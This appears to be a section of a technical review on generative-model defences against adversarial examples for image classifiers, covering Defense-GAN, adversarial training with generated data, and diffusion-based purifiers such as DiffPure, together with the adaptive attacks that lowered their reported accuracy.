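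A better search helps less against an attacker who works within the generator's range. In the first on-manifold attacks on Defense-GAN, search errors sometimes even helped the defender.

### How large should the range be?

A generator with a small range loses details of clean images, and one with a large range can reproduce the perturbation. If the range is flat, the trade-off has a simple form. Let m be the distance from a clean image x to the range, and let δ∥ be the part of the perturbation that runs along the range. The projection of the attacked image then differs from x by

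m² + ‖δ∥‖²

in squared distance. Adding directions to the range can reduce m but can also increase δ∥. *MANI-Pure* blames both limited image quality and adaptive attacks for holding back purification with GANs, and improving the first by enlarging the range can make the second worse.

Chen and colleagues found clear signs of this in a different defence, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which trains one variational autoencoder per class and picks the class whose autoencoder reconstructs the image best. When each autoencoder's code grew from 8 to 32 numbers, the average distortion needed to fool ABS fell from 4.85 to 3.90. The autoencoder for 3s could reproduce a 5 well with 32 numbers but not with 8. Restricting the search to codes that were common in the training data did not help significantly.

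For Defense-GAN, the same change in code length reduced the distortion by only 3%. If the range were flat and randomly oriented, four times as many directions should have halved the distortion. The shortest codes may have lost so much detail that the reconstructions of clean digits lay closer to the classifier's boundary, which would cancel the benefit of a smaller range.

Chen and colleagues suggest matching the length of the code to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of ways real images vary. That would avoid unnecessary directions, but it would not ensure that the generator's range has the same shape as the data manifold, or that the classifier is right everywhere on that manifold.

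### Recent theories of the manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a theory that attributes adversarial examples more to the classifier's behaviour away from real data. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Another measure gives at least 500 and about 20, respectively. A set that extends in so many dimensions comes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to reach the wrong class.

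Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust. The absolute dimension counts are less certain, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network classified it with high confidence. The noise varies in every dimension, and some of that variation probably remained in the samples. The theory gives a good reason to project, since most of each class region lies far from real images, but it doesn't explain the errors that remain within the generator's range.

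*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It splits the risk from attacks into a part near the manifold and a part far from it, and assumes the distant part is small because real data rarely occur there. That assumption is doubtful for security, since an attacker can choose inputs that would almost never occur naturally.

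Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates where on the manifold a small change could cause an error from whether a particular attack can find that change. Defense-GAN illustrates the difference, because the vulnerable images existed before anyone had an attack that could reliably exploit them.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purified inputs respond to small changes and found that purification rarely reversed a perturbation and more often weakened or redirected it. A correct label after purification is therefore poor evidence that the perturbation is gone, and an attacker who plans for purification may still be able to use what remains.

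## Does a generator help more in training than at run time?

For robustness to small perturbations, a generator has been more useful as a source of training images than as a filter for inputs. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) point out in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* that projecting inputs with a generator often leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before. Training can change the classifier itself, and developers then need the generator only during training, as with the boundary samples for out-of-distribution detection. Each new input goes straight to the classifier.

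Most of this work builds on adversarial training, which looks for classifier weights θ that solve

min over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(C_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here C_θ is the classifier, L its loss, and xᵢ a training image with label yᵢ. For each batch, PGD searches for perturbations δ that raise the loss, and an update to θ then lowers the loss on the attacked images. A generator can supply either a new kind of attacked image or more images to attack.

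### Training on pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues turned their latent-pair attack on Defense-GAN into a training method, the Robust Manifold Defense. It searches for two codes whose images are close together but get different outputs, and trains the classifier to treat them alike:

min over θ: μ · max over z, z′: L(C_θ(G(z)), C_θ(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average of L(C_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε

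The weight μ balances the two terms, and η is the largest expected distance from a real image to the generator's range. As in the attack, the limit comes from the triangle inequality, but it is larger by ε here because an attacked image x′ can be up to η + ε from its nearest point G(z′) in the range.

Jalal and colleagues conclude that a classifier that handles all such pairs is safe from attacks on real images. But the triangle inequality only limits the distance between the two generated images. The classifier receives x′ rather than G(z′), so it can mislabel x′ even if it labels G(z′) correctly.

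Their MNIST experiment combined latent pairs with PGD training. They started with a classifier already trained with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They then made one update on 50 latent pairs, ran five more epochs of PGD training, and repeated these two steps about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN. The table gives accuracy on test digits attacked with 40-step PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable outputs under attack.

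| Training method | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| PGD training with latent pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

About 500 pairs made a surprisingly large difference. Jalal and colleagues observed that PGD training alone eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but levelled off at about 90% on test images. They suggest that the latent pairs push the classifier out of a poor local minimum, and that further PGD training then finds a better one. With too many pairs, the classifier overfit to flaws in the generated images and could end up guessing at random.

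The classifier had trained only for perturbations of up to 1.5, yet it lost just one percentage point at the larger budget of 2.5, while the other two lost 14 and 22. When a larger budget barely improves an attack, that can be a sign of obfuscated gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 changed almost nothing, but that would also happen if the gradients were misleading. Jalal and colleagues report no gradient-free attack on this classifier, so the 96.26% is weaker evidence than it looks.

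They also trained a CelebA classifier against latent pairs. The share of generated pairs that received different labels fell from 57% to 22%, and accuracy on clean faces stayed at 97%. The classifier learnt to resist the attack it trained on, but these results don't measure how it handles perturbed photographs.

### Combining pixel and latent attacks

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested whether training in latent space protects against pixel attacks. They wanted a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, so that errors in the generator could not confound the results.

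They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph x, including 7,200 others kept for testing, they searched for the intermediate code w that minimised

LPIPS(g(w), x) + ‖g(w) − x‖₁

where g is the part of StyleGAN that turns w into an image, and LPIPS is a perceptual distance computed from a network's features. They then replaced each photograph with g(w) and kept its label. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, therefore lies exactly in the generator's range.

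A pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and a latent attack could change each entry of the latent vector w by up to 0.02. Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT) trains on the sum of the losses from both attacks. The table shows accuracy on the On-Manifold ImageNet test set, where both attacks took 50 steps.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
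| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks only | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attacks only | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Latent training improved accuracy on clean images but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. Lin and colleagues explain that it never trains the classifier on images outside the generator's range. In the earlier two-dimensional example, latent training would only move inputs along the line, so it would leave the classifier's weight on the perpendicular direction v unchanged. The argument for the Robust Manifold Defense has the same gap, which is a likely reason its MNIST version also needed ordinary PGD training.

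DMAT was more accurate than pixel training on clean images and under latent attacks, and only one point worse under pixel attacks. It also did better against all seven types of attack that neither method had trained on. For example, accuracy rose from 19.8% to 31.8% when the attacker added artificial fog, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an ℓ2 attack. However, DMAT takes more computation because each training step computes two attacks.

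Most of the benefit carried over to the original photographs, which lie outside the generator's range. DMAT reached 74.7% accuracy on clean images and 36.3% under fog, compared with 71.1% and 23.3% for pixel training. However, the drop in accuracy under the pixel attack was larger, from 37.3% with pixel training to 34.6% with DMAT. Adding latent attacks to TRADES likewise reduced accuracy under the pixel attack, from 46.1% to 42.6%. DMAT thus resists a wider range of attacks but is slightly less robust to the one that most benchmarks measure.

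### Generated images as extra training data

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. Against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 classifier of 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when trained with photographs from outside the dataset and 57.14% without them. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) asked whether generated images could close this gap.

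They trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the same 50,000 images. They then drew a million images from the generator, labelled them with that classifier, and adversarially trained a new classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. The table compares sources of extra images for the same classifier architecture. Coverage is the share of real test images matched at least once when each of 10,000 generated images is matched to its closest real test image, judged by a network's features.

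| Source of extra images | FID (lower is better) | Coverage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 12.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 33.8% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.1% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.3% | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 49.1% | 60.73% |

The diffusion model improved robust accuracy by 6.3 points and the better GAN improved it by 3.7, although the GAN had the better FID. The small difference in coverage is unlikely to explain this gap on its own. Gowal and colleagues also found signs that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training images, which would make its samples less useful as new data. Newer GANs produce more varied images, so they might narrow the gap.

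Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, also found that diffusion models helped more than GANs and that FID did not predict which generator would help most. They prove a limit on how much robustness can change between generated and real data. Let Rob be the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier mislabels. If both datasets contain the classes in the same proportions, then

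|Rob(generated) − Rob(real)| ≤ W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of the same class, averaged over classes. To see why, pair each real image with a generated one of the same class at distance d. If the generated image has an error at distance r, that error is at most r + d from the real image, and the same holds in reverse. For photographs the guarantee is probably too loose to be useful, because two different pictures of a cat are much further apart than any normal perturbation budget.

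W is also hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues rank generators with a different measure. They train a discriminator to separate real from generated images while an attacker perturbs both. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network separated them almost perfectly for every generator tested, so ordinary discriminators could not rank the generators. With an attacker, accuracy falls faster as the budget ε grows if the two sets of images are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this curve and chance:

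ARC = ∫ (A(ε) − ½) dε

where A(ε) is the best accuracy a discriminator can reach at budget ε. In their tests, a lower ARC correctly predicted which generators would improve robustness more.

Even the extremely blurry Gaussian samples seemed to help a little. Gowal and colleagues prove that a classifier with unlimited capacity can learn as well from generated images as from real ones under three conditions. The ordinary classifier must label all realistic images correctly, the generator must not produce adversarial examples for it, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. A smaller classifier needs generated images that follow the real distribution more closely. In practice, generated images can help even when their labels are quite poor. Diffusion images labelled by a classifier that was only 74% accurate still raised robust accuracy to 58.15%.

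These conditions help explain why an imperfect generator can work in training but fail at run time. Training draws codes at random, so an image that is half 3 and half 8 does little harm if it is rare. Defense-GAN searches for a code at run time, and that search can still end at such an image.

### Where adversarial training stands

With 100 million images from a diffusion model and a larger classifier, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that the best classifier of 2020 reached with extra real photographs. The standard leaderboard for such results is RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness.

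The top CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench collection has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using 500 million samples with seven generated images for every real one. Another of their classifiers trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%, although the generator had learnt from real ones. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy against perturbations of about the same size.

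*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal activations. An extra loss term trains the classifier so that its features for an attacked image match the diffusion model's features for the same image. This raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million generated images, and from 55.27% to 57.71% without them. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, generated images raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and matching features raised it further to 56.42%. The top ImageNet model in RobustBench has 59.68%.

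More data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Attacking every training image with ten PGD steps makes training take about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of classifiers and fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the classifier and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas predict that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards.

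Some of the remaining error may come from the benchmark. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model, and GPT-4 labelled them too. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some showed a different one. Without those images, the model's accuracy would be 79.49%. Three people is a very small sample, but the finding is plausible because an attack on a robust classifier often has to change what the picture shows.

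### What a defender gains and loses

A classifier trained on generated images needs no inversion at run time, so it is as fast as any other classifier of its size. Evaluators can also compute its gradients directly, which makes its reported accuracy more trustworthy than Defense-GAN's original figures, although a stronger attack could still lower it. RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at run time (Defense-GAN uses both), because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. Its leaderboard therefore can't be used to compare training on generated images with the best run-time purification.

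The main practical drawback of using a generator in training is that someone has to retrain the classifier, which is impossible if a company only has access to another firm's finished model. Projection leaves the classifier unchanged. Robustness to one kind of change may also not carry over to others. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary classifier was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. They note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

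Adversarial training also doesn't remove perturbations from an input or detect whether the input is unfamiliar, so a system that has to reject unfamiliar inputs needs a separate detector.

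## Do StyleGAN and diffusion models purify inputs better?

Purification is still useful to anyone who can't retrain a classifier, and diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for this purpose. A diffusion model purified photographs of faces better than StyleGAN2 in a direct comparison. But stronger attacks have since cut the reported accuracy of diffusion purifiers by tens of percentage points, much as adaptive attacks did to Defense-GAN.

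### Drowning the perturbation in noise

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use only the last part of this process. Their method, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to an incoming image, lets the diffusion model remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noised image is

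x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

where xₐ is the possibly attacked image and ε is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel value. The number t\*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the image moves towards pure noise, and α falls from 1 to almost 0 as t\* grows.

On CIFAR-10, t\* = 0.1 is a typical choice. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Relative to the image, that is about 43 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Denoising then takes about a hundred small steps. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, and the program moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.

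Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images keeps shrinking as noise increases, which makes the two harder to tell apart. As Nguyen, Ta and colleagues point out in *NADD* (2026), this result about distributions doesn't guarantee that a particular image keeps its label after purification. With too much noise, purification can turn a picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog.

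A second theorem limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C₁ + ½ log(1/α) · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ grows with the number of pixels, and C₂ depends on how large the network's estimates can be. The last two terms increase with t\*, so the bound is smallest when there is no noise at all. It therefore describes the cost of adding noise but not the benefit. It is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.1, the second term alone is at least seven times as long as the largest perturbation allowed by a budget of 8/255.

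In the experiments, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell steadily as t\* increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best t\* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. Increasing t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4%.

Unlike Defense-GAN, DiffPure doesn't search for a latent code, so it can't get stuck in a poor match. Its output also isn't confined to a generator's narrow range, so it can keep details that a GAN would lose. The noise covers the perturbation whichever direction it points, including along the data manifold, where projection leaves it untouched. However, the noise doesn't remove the perturbation, because the noised image still contains xₐ. Even a perturbation much weaker than the noise can push the denoising towards the wrong class.

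### StyleGAN2 and DiffPure on the same faces

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with StyleGAN2 and with NVAE, a variational autoencoder that has many layers of latent codes. They used CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photographs, and two classifiers, one that decides whether the person wears glasses and one that decides whether the person is smiling. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The attacker used BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing gradients, and averaged each gradient over several random runs.

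For StyleGAN2, they tried three ways of inverting each image, all in the extended latent space W+. The first was a 500-step search that minimised a perceptual distance, the second was an encoder, and the third was a search that started from an encoder's estimate. NVAE simply encoded and decoded each image.

| Purifier | Glasses: clean | Glasses: attacked | Smiling: clean | Smiling: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
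| NVAE | 99.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| StyleGAN2, search | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder then search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure, t\* = 0.4 | 93.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| DiffPure, t\* = 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The purifiers that reproduced clean faces best gave almost no protection. NVAE and the searches in W+ are flexible enough to copy the perturbation along with the face, the same problem Defense-GAN had when its search ran too long. The encoder on its own made rougher copies and did much better under attack. DiffPure did better still under attack, but its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower than the encoder's.

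DiffPure's lead may be smaller than it looks. The attacks on Defense-GAN suggested that BPDA is weaker against a purifier that changes the image a lot, which favours DiffPure over a purifier like NVAE that copies the image closely. An attacker could also compute exact gradients through an encoder and a generator, since both are ordinary networks, and that might lower the encoder's 75.0% considerably. BPDA can overstate DiffPure's robustness too. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA but 70.6% when Nie and colleagues attacked it with gradients through the denoising steps.

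Glasses are uncommon in celebrity photographs, so a purifier that tended to erase them would still score well on the first task. The second task is harder, and DiffPure's best result on it, 59.1%, is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

### GAN purifiers since then

One way to stop a StyleGAN from copying the perturbation is to throw part of the code away. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, use the fact that StyleGAN2 and NVAE take a series of codes, the first of which control coarse features and the last fine detail. An encoder finds the codes zᵢᵉ of the incoming image, the program draws random codes zᵢˢ, and it mixes them:

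zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · zᵢᵉ + αᵢ · zᵢˢ

The weight αᵢ is small for the coarse codes and large for the fine ones. The simplest rule sets αᵢ = (i + 1)/N for N codes numbered from zero. With 18 codes, the first keeps 94% of the original and the last is entirely new. The generator needs no further training.

The reasoning is that coarse features usually determine the class, while a small perturbation can affect only the details. An attacker would then have to change a coarse code without visibly changing the picture. That may be easier than it sounds, because the encoder is a neural network, and a small change to its input can change its output a lot.

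Serez and colleagues tested three classification tasks: telling male from female faces with StyleGAN2, recognising 100 identities with NVAE, and distinguishing four types of car with another StyleGAN2. They chose the two StyleGAN2 tasks partly because the encoders reconstruct images imperfectly and would have lost finer distinctions. The attacker knew the whole system and averaged gradients over up to 32 random runs. The main attacks were Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, with AutoAttack as an additional test. DeepFool repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest class boundary. All three attacks measured perturbations by their ℓ2 norm.

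The results are curves of attack success against perturbation size, so there is no single robust accuracy. On male and female faces, all the purifiers did about equally well. The adversarial training method TRADES beat them under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner but failed under AutoAttack. On identities and cars, the best defence was generally ND-VAE, an autoencoder trained on attacked images, and the pre-trained generators did almost as well. Each curve uses only 100 images, so chance alone could move a success rate by up to ten percentage points, and small differences between the methods mean little.

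The method also changes images drastically. In the male-or-female task, the purified picture often shows a different person of the same sex, which doesn't matter for that classification but makes the picture useless for most other purposes. In the identity and car tasks, Serez and colleagues limited the weights in their optimised version to 0.7 because replacing more of the codes had badly reduced accuracy on clean images.

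Developers can also train a purifier specifically to defend a classifier. In *Adversarial Training on Purification* (2024), Guang Lin and co-authors fine-tune a generative purifier on attacked images so that a fixed classifier labels its output correctly. This moves adversarial training from the classifier to the purifier, but the defense then depends on the choice of training attack, a drawback that Defense-GAN and DiffPure avoid.

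### Stronger attacks on diffusion purifiers

A direct attack on DiffPure requires the gradient of its output with respect to its input, computed through about a hundred denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result takes memory proportional to the number of steps, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only constant memory. When AutoAttack used these gradients on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.6%. The best network of the same design in their comparison that was adversarially trained without extra photographs had 65.2%.

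The adjoint method only approximates the gradients, and Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence from Lee and Kim that it can make a defence look more robust than it is. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim proposed a more precise approximation, in which the attacker runs the denoising in fewer, longer steps so that the exact gradient of this shortened process fits in memory. They also recommended PGD with gradients averaged over many random runs, because AutoAttack's standard version is mainly meant for defences without randomness.

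*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) quotes two later re-evaluations, which lowered the figures further. The table lists CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure and close variants, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Reported by | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | Nie and colleagues | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| BPDA, averaged over random runs | Nie and colleagues | 89.0% | 81.4% |
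| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| PGD, averaged over random runs | Nguyen and colleagues | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| 200 steps, each averaged over 20 random runs | Hoang and colleagues, quoting Li and co-authors | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| Attacker also knows the random numbers | Hoang and colleagues, quoting Liu and co-authors | 85.9% | 16.8% |

The classifiers and noise settings vary, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. (The first accuracy under attack is higher than the clean accuracy because it comes from a sample of 512 images.) But the overall drop in accuracy is far too large for these details to explain. An attack that ignores the purifier has no effect, while one that averages over the purifier's randomness for long enough gets more than half of the images past it.

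The last row tests how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the perturbation rather than from being unpredictable. If the attacker knows which noise the defence will draw, DiffPure becomes a fixed function, and any remaining accuracy must come from what it does to the image. Liu and co-authors also tested a variant with a different sampler, which kept only 5.0% accuracy. An earlier ablation by Nie and colleagues also suggested that randomness contributes to the robustness. When they stopped adding fresh noise during denoising, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

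A defender can draw new random numbers for every image and keep them secret, so a real attacker would do worse than the last row shows. Still, randomness is weak protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If an attacked image fools the system on one run in ten, submitting it twenty times gives an 88% chance of at least one success.

These results also reverse the comparison with adversarial training. In Nguyen and colleagues' table, an adversarially trained network of the same design keeps 66.0% accuracy under PGD, about 19 points more than DiffPure. DiffPure's remaining advantage is that it doesn't depend on the kind of perturbation. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list an adversarially trained network that keeps 70.7% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained against, but 8.5% under an ℓ1 attack and 29.0% under an ℓ2 attack. DiffPure keeps 42.2%, 44.3% and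 60.8% under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 8/255, 12 and 1, respectively.

### More noise, or noise in better places

DiffPure adds equally strong noise everywhere, although attacks don't change all parts of an image's frequency spectrum equally. High frequencies are fine textures and sharp edges, and low frequencies are broad shapes. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that common attacks concentrate on high frequencies, where natural images are usually weak. It divides the spectrum into bands, measures the average strength Mᵢ of each, and gives it a weight of

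wᵢ = 1/(Mᵢ^γ + ε₀)

so that weak bands count for more. A reverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map that sets how much noise each pixel receives. During denoising, a second component keeps the low-frequency content close to that of the incoming image.

With CLIP, a large pre-trained image and text model, as the classifier, the method had 94.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.7% for CLIP alone. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 91.0% under PGD, 92.2% under AutoAttack and 88.7% under BPDA. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 73.1% on clean images and, at 4/255, 67.3% under PGD, 68.9% under AutoAttack and 67.3% under BPDA.

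The PGD and BPDA attacks took only 10 steps and averaged 10 random runs per step. DiffPure scored 85.6% under PGD in the same CIFAR-10 test, one point below its clean accuracy, but longer attacks have cut its accuracy below 50%, albeit with other classifiers. The 91.0% is therefore weak evidence of how the new method would fare against longer attacks. Keeping the low frequencies is also a risk. Attacks may favour high frequencies only because attackers have had no reason to avoid them, and an attacker who knew about this defence could put the perturbation in the low frequencies, which the purifier preserves.

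Nguyen and colleagues go the other way and add far more noise. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best noise level had a standard deviation of 16, compared with about 0.34 for DiffPure at t\* = 0.1. So much noise would normally wipe out the picture. Their method, NADD, therefore pulls each denoising step towards a target near the incoming image:

target = xₐ + u

where u points in a random direction and has a length between two chosen limits. The lower limit is meant to keep the output from copying the perturbation, and the upper limit to keep the right class. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end. The stop is essential, because when the pull continued to the last step, accuracy under attack was close to zero.

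On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, NADD kept 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.2% on clean images. In the same comparison, DiffPure kept 38.7% under attack, and Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times, kept 42.2%. Nguyen and colleagues call 44.2% a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained networks they list date from 2019 to 2021. Huang and colleagues list a newer adversarially trained network that kept 59.6% under AutoAttack at the same budget, with a larger and more modern classifier.

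AutoAttack may also have been too weak a test for NADD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD with 200 steps. The PGD figure is clearly better than DiffPure's 46.8% but below the adversarially trained network's 66.0%. NADD needs at most 38 denoising steps, few enough to compute full gradients without the adjoint method, so its figures are easier to trust than DiffPure's original ones.

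### A purifier with no secrets

Hoang and colleagues removed the randomness instead. Their method, PurSAMERE, is a search, like Defense-GAN, but it moves the pixels directly instead of a latent code. It looks for an image x near the input that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged, by minimising

R(x) = (1/σ²) · average of ‖x − D(x + σξ)‖²

Here ξ is Gaussian noise, σ is its strength, and D(x + σξ) is the denoiser's estimate of the original image. At each of 232 noise levels, from strong to weak, the program estimates R from four noise samples and takes one step. It also favors images whose R stays low after a small shift, to avoid dips in R caused by errors in the denoiser. The noise samples come from fixed seeds, so the same input always gives the same output.

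Under idealised assumptions, the search ends at a local peak of the probability density. Peaks are stable, but in high dimensions they are not typical of real images. This is probably one reason why training the classifier on purified images as well as ordinary ones helped.

In the main test, the attacker knew the classifier, the purifier and the seeds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.7% on clean images and 69.1% after a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. After a 200-step attack on 1,000 images, it was 67.9%. The result depends heavily on how far the search may move from the input. Reducing the ℓ2 limit on this distance from 3 to 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 48.2%.

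Hoang and colleagues compare this with 39.2%, the best result among four diffusion purifiers tested by Liu and co-authors, but the evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. The attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA, which had greatly overstated Defense-GAN's robustness. Knowing the random numbers helps the attacker, but a gradient that ignores 232 steps of optimisation still hinders the attack. An attack with better gradients, or one that needs no gradients, would be a much more convincing test.

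### Running time and one-step generators

DiffPure is slow because every denoising step runs a large network. Nie and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image at t\* = 0.15 on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. They considered the method unsuitable for real-time use.

Later papers report quite different times for DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds with 100 steps on a newer H100 card. On the same card, NADD took 1.1 seconds with 29 steps, and Lee and Kim's eight runs took 47 seconds. Huang and colleagues report about 53 seconds for DiffPure and 0.2 seconds for their own method, DBLP. Times are comparable only within the same paper, but on that basis NADD is several times faster than DiffPure, and DBLP is over 200 times faster.

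DBLP gets its speed from consistency distillation. An ordinary diffusion model takes many small steps along a path from noise to image. Distillation trains a network to jump from any point on that path to the final image, so one or a few passes are enough. Huang and colleagues add adversarial perturbations to the training images and teach the network to jump to the clean version. Taking so few steps loses detail, so they also give the network a map of the edges in the incoming image.

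With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 classifier, DBLP reports 75.6% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, 74.8% under AutoAttack and about 78% on clean images. These figures are far higher than NADD's, but they come from a different test and show some of the usual warning signs of a weak attack. Doubling the budget to 8/255 and the number of PGD steps to 200 lowered accuracy only slightly, to 74.2%. At 8/255, Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model, lowered it to 63.0% in only 10 steps, so the 200-step attack had missed many perturbations that would have worked. Accuracy under Diff-PGD was 38.2% when Huang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. They had trained the purifier on perturbations aimed at ResNet-50, so some of its protection may not carry over to other classifiers.

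Purification is thus returning to one-step and few-step generators for speed, but the new ones are distilled diffusion models. NADD, DBLP, PurSAMERE and *MANI-Pure* all build on diffusion or closely related models. GANs were already fast, since an encoder for StyleGAN can invert a face in a few hundredths of a second and the generator needs only one more pass. But a GAN has to find a code for the incoming image before it can purify it. A distilled diffusion model can start from a noised copy of the input, and the defender can directly control how much of the original to keep by adjusting the amount of noise.

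## Where have these methods been applied outside image benchmarks?

Researchers have used GANs to look for attacks on water plants, clean recordings of speech and remove the triggers of hidden backdoors. The results are mixed and come from laboratory tests, mostly on recorded data. Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection*, reviewed 128 papers and found that half of the methods used image data. The most common applications were medicine (19%), surveillance (15%) and intrusion detection (13%).

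### Sensor readings from water plants

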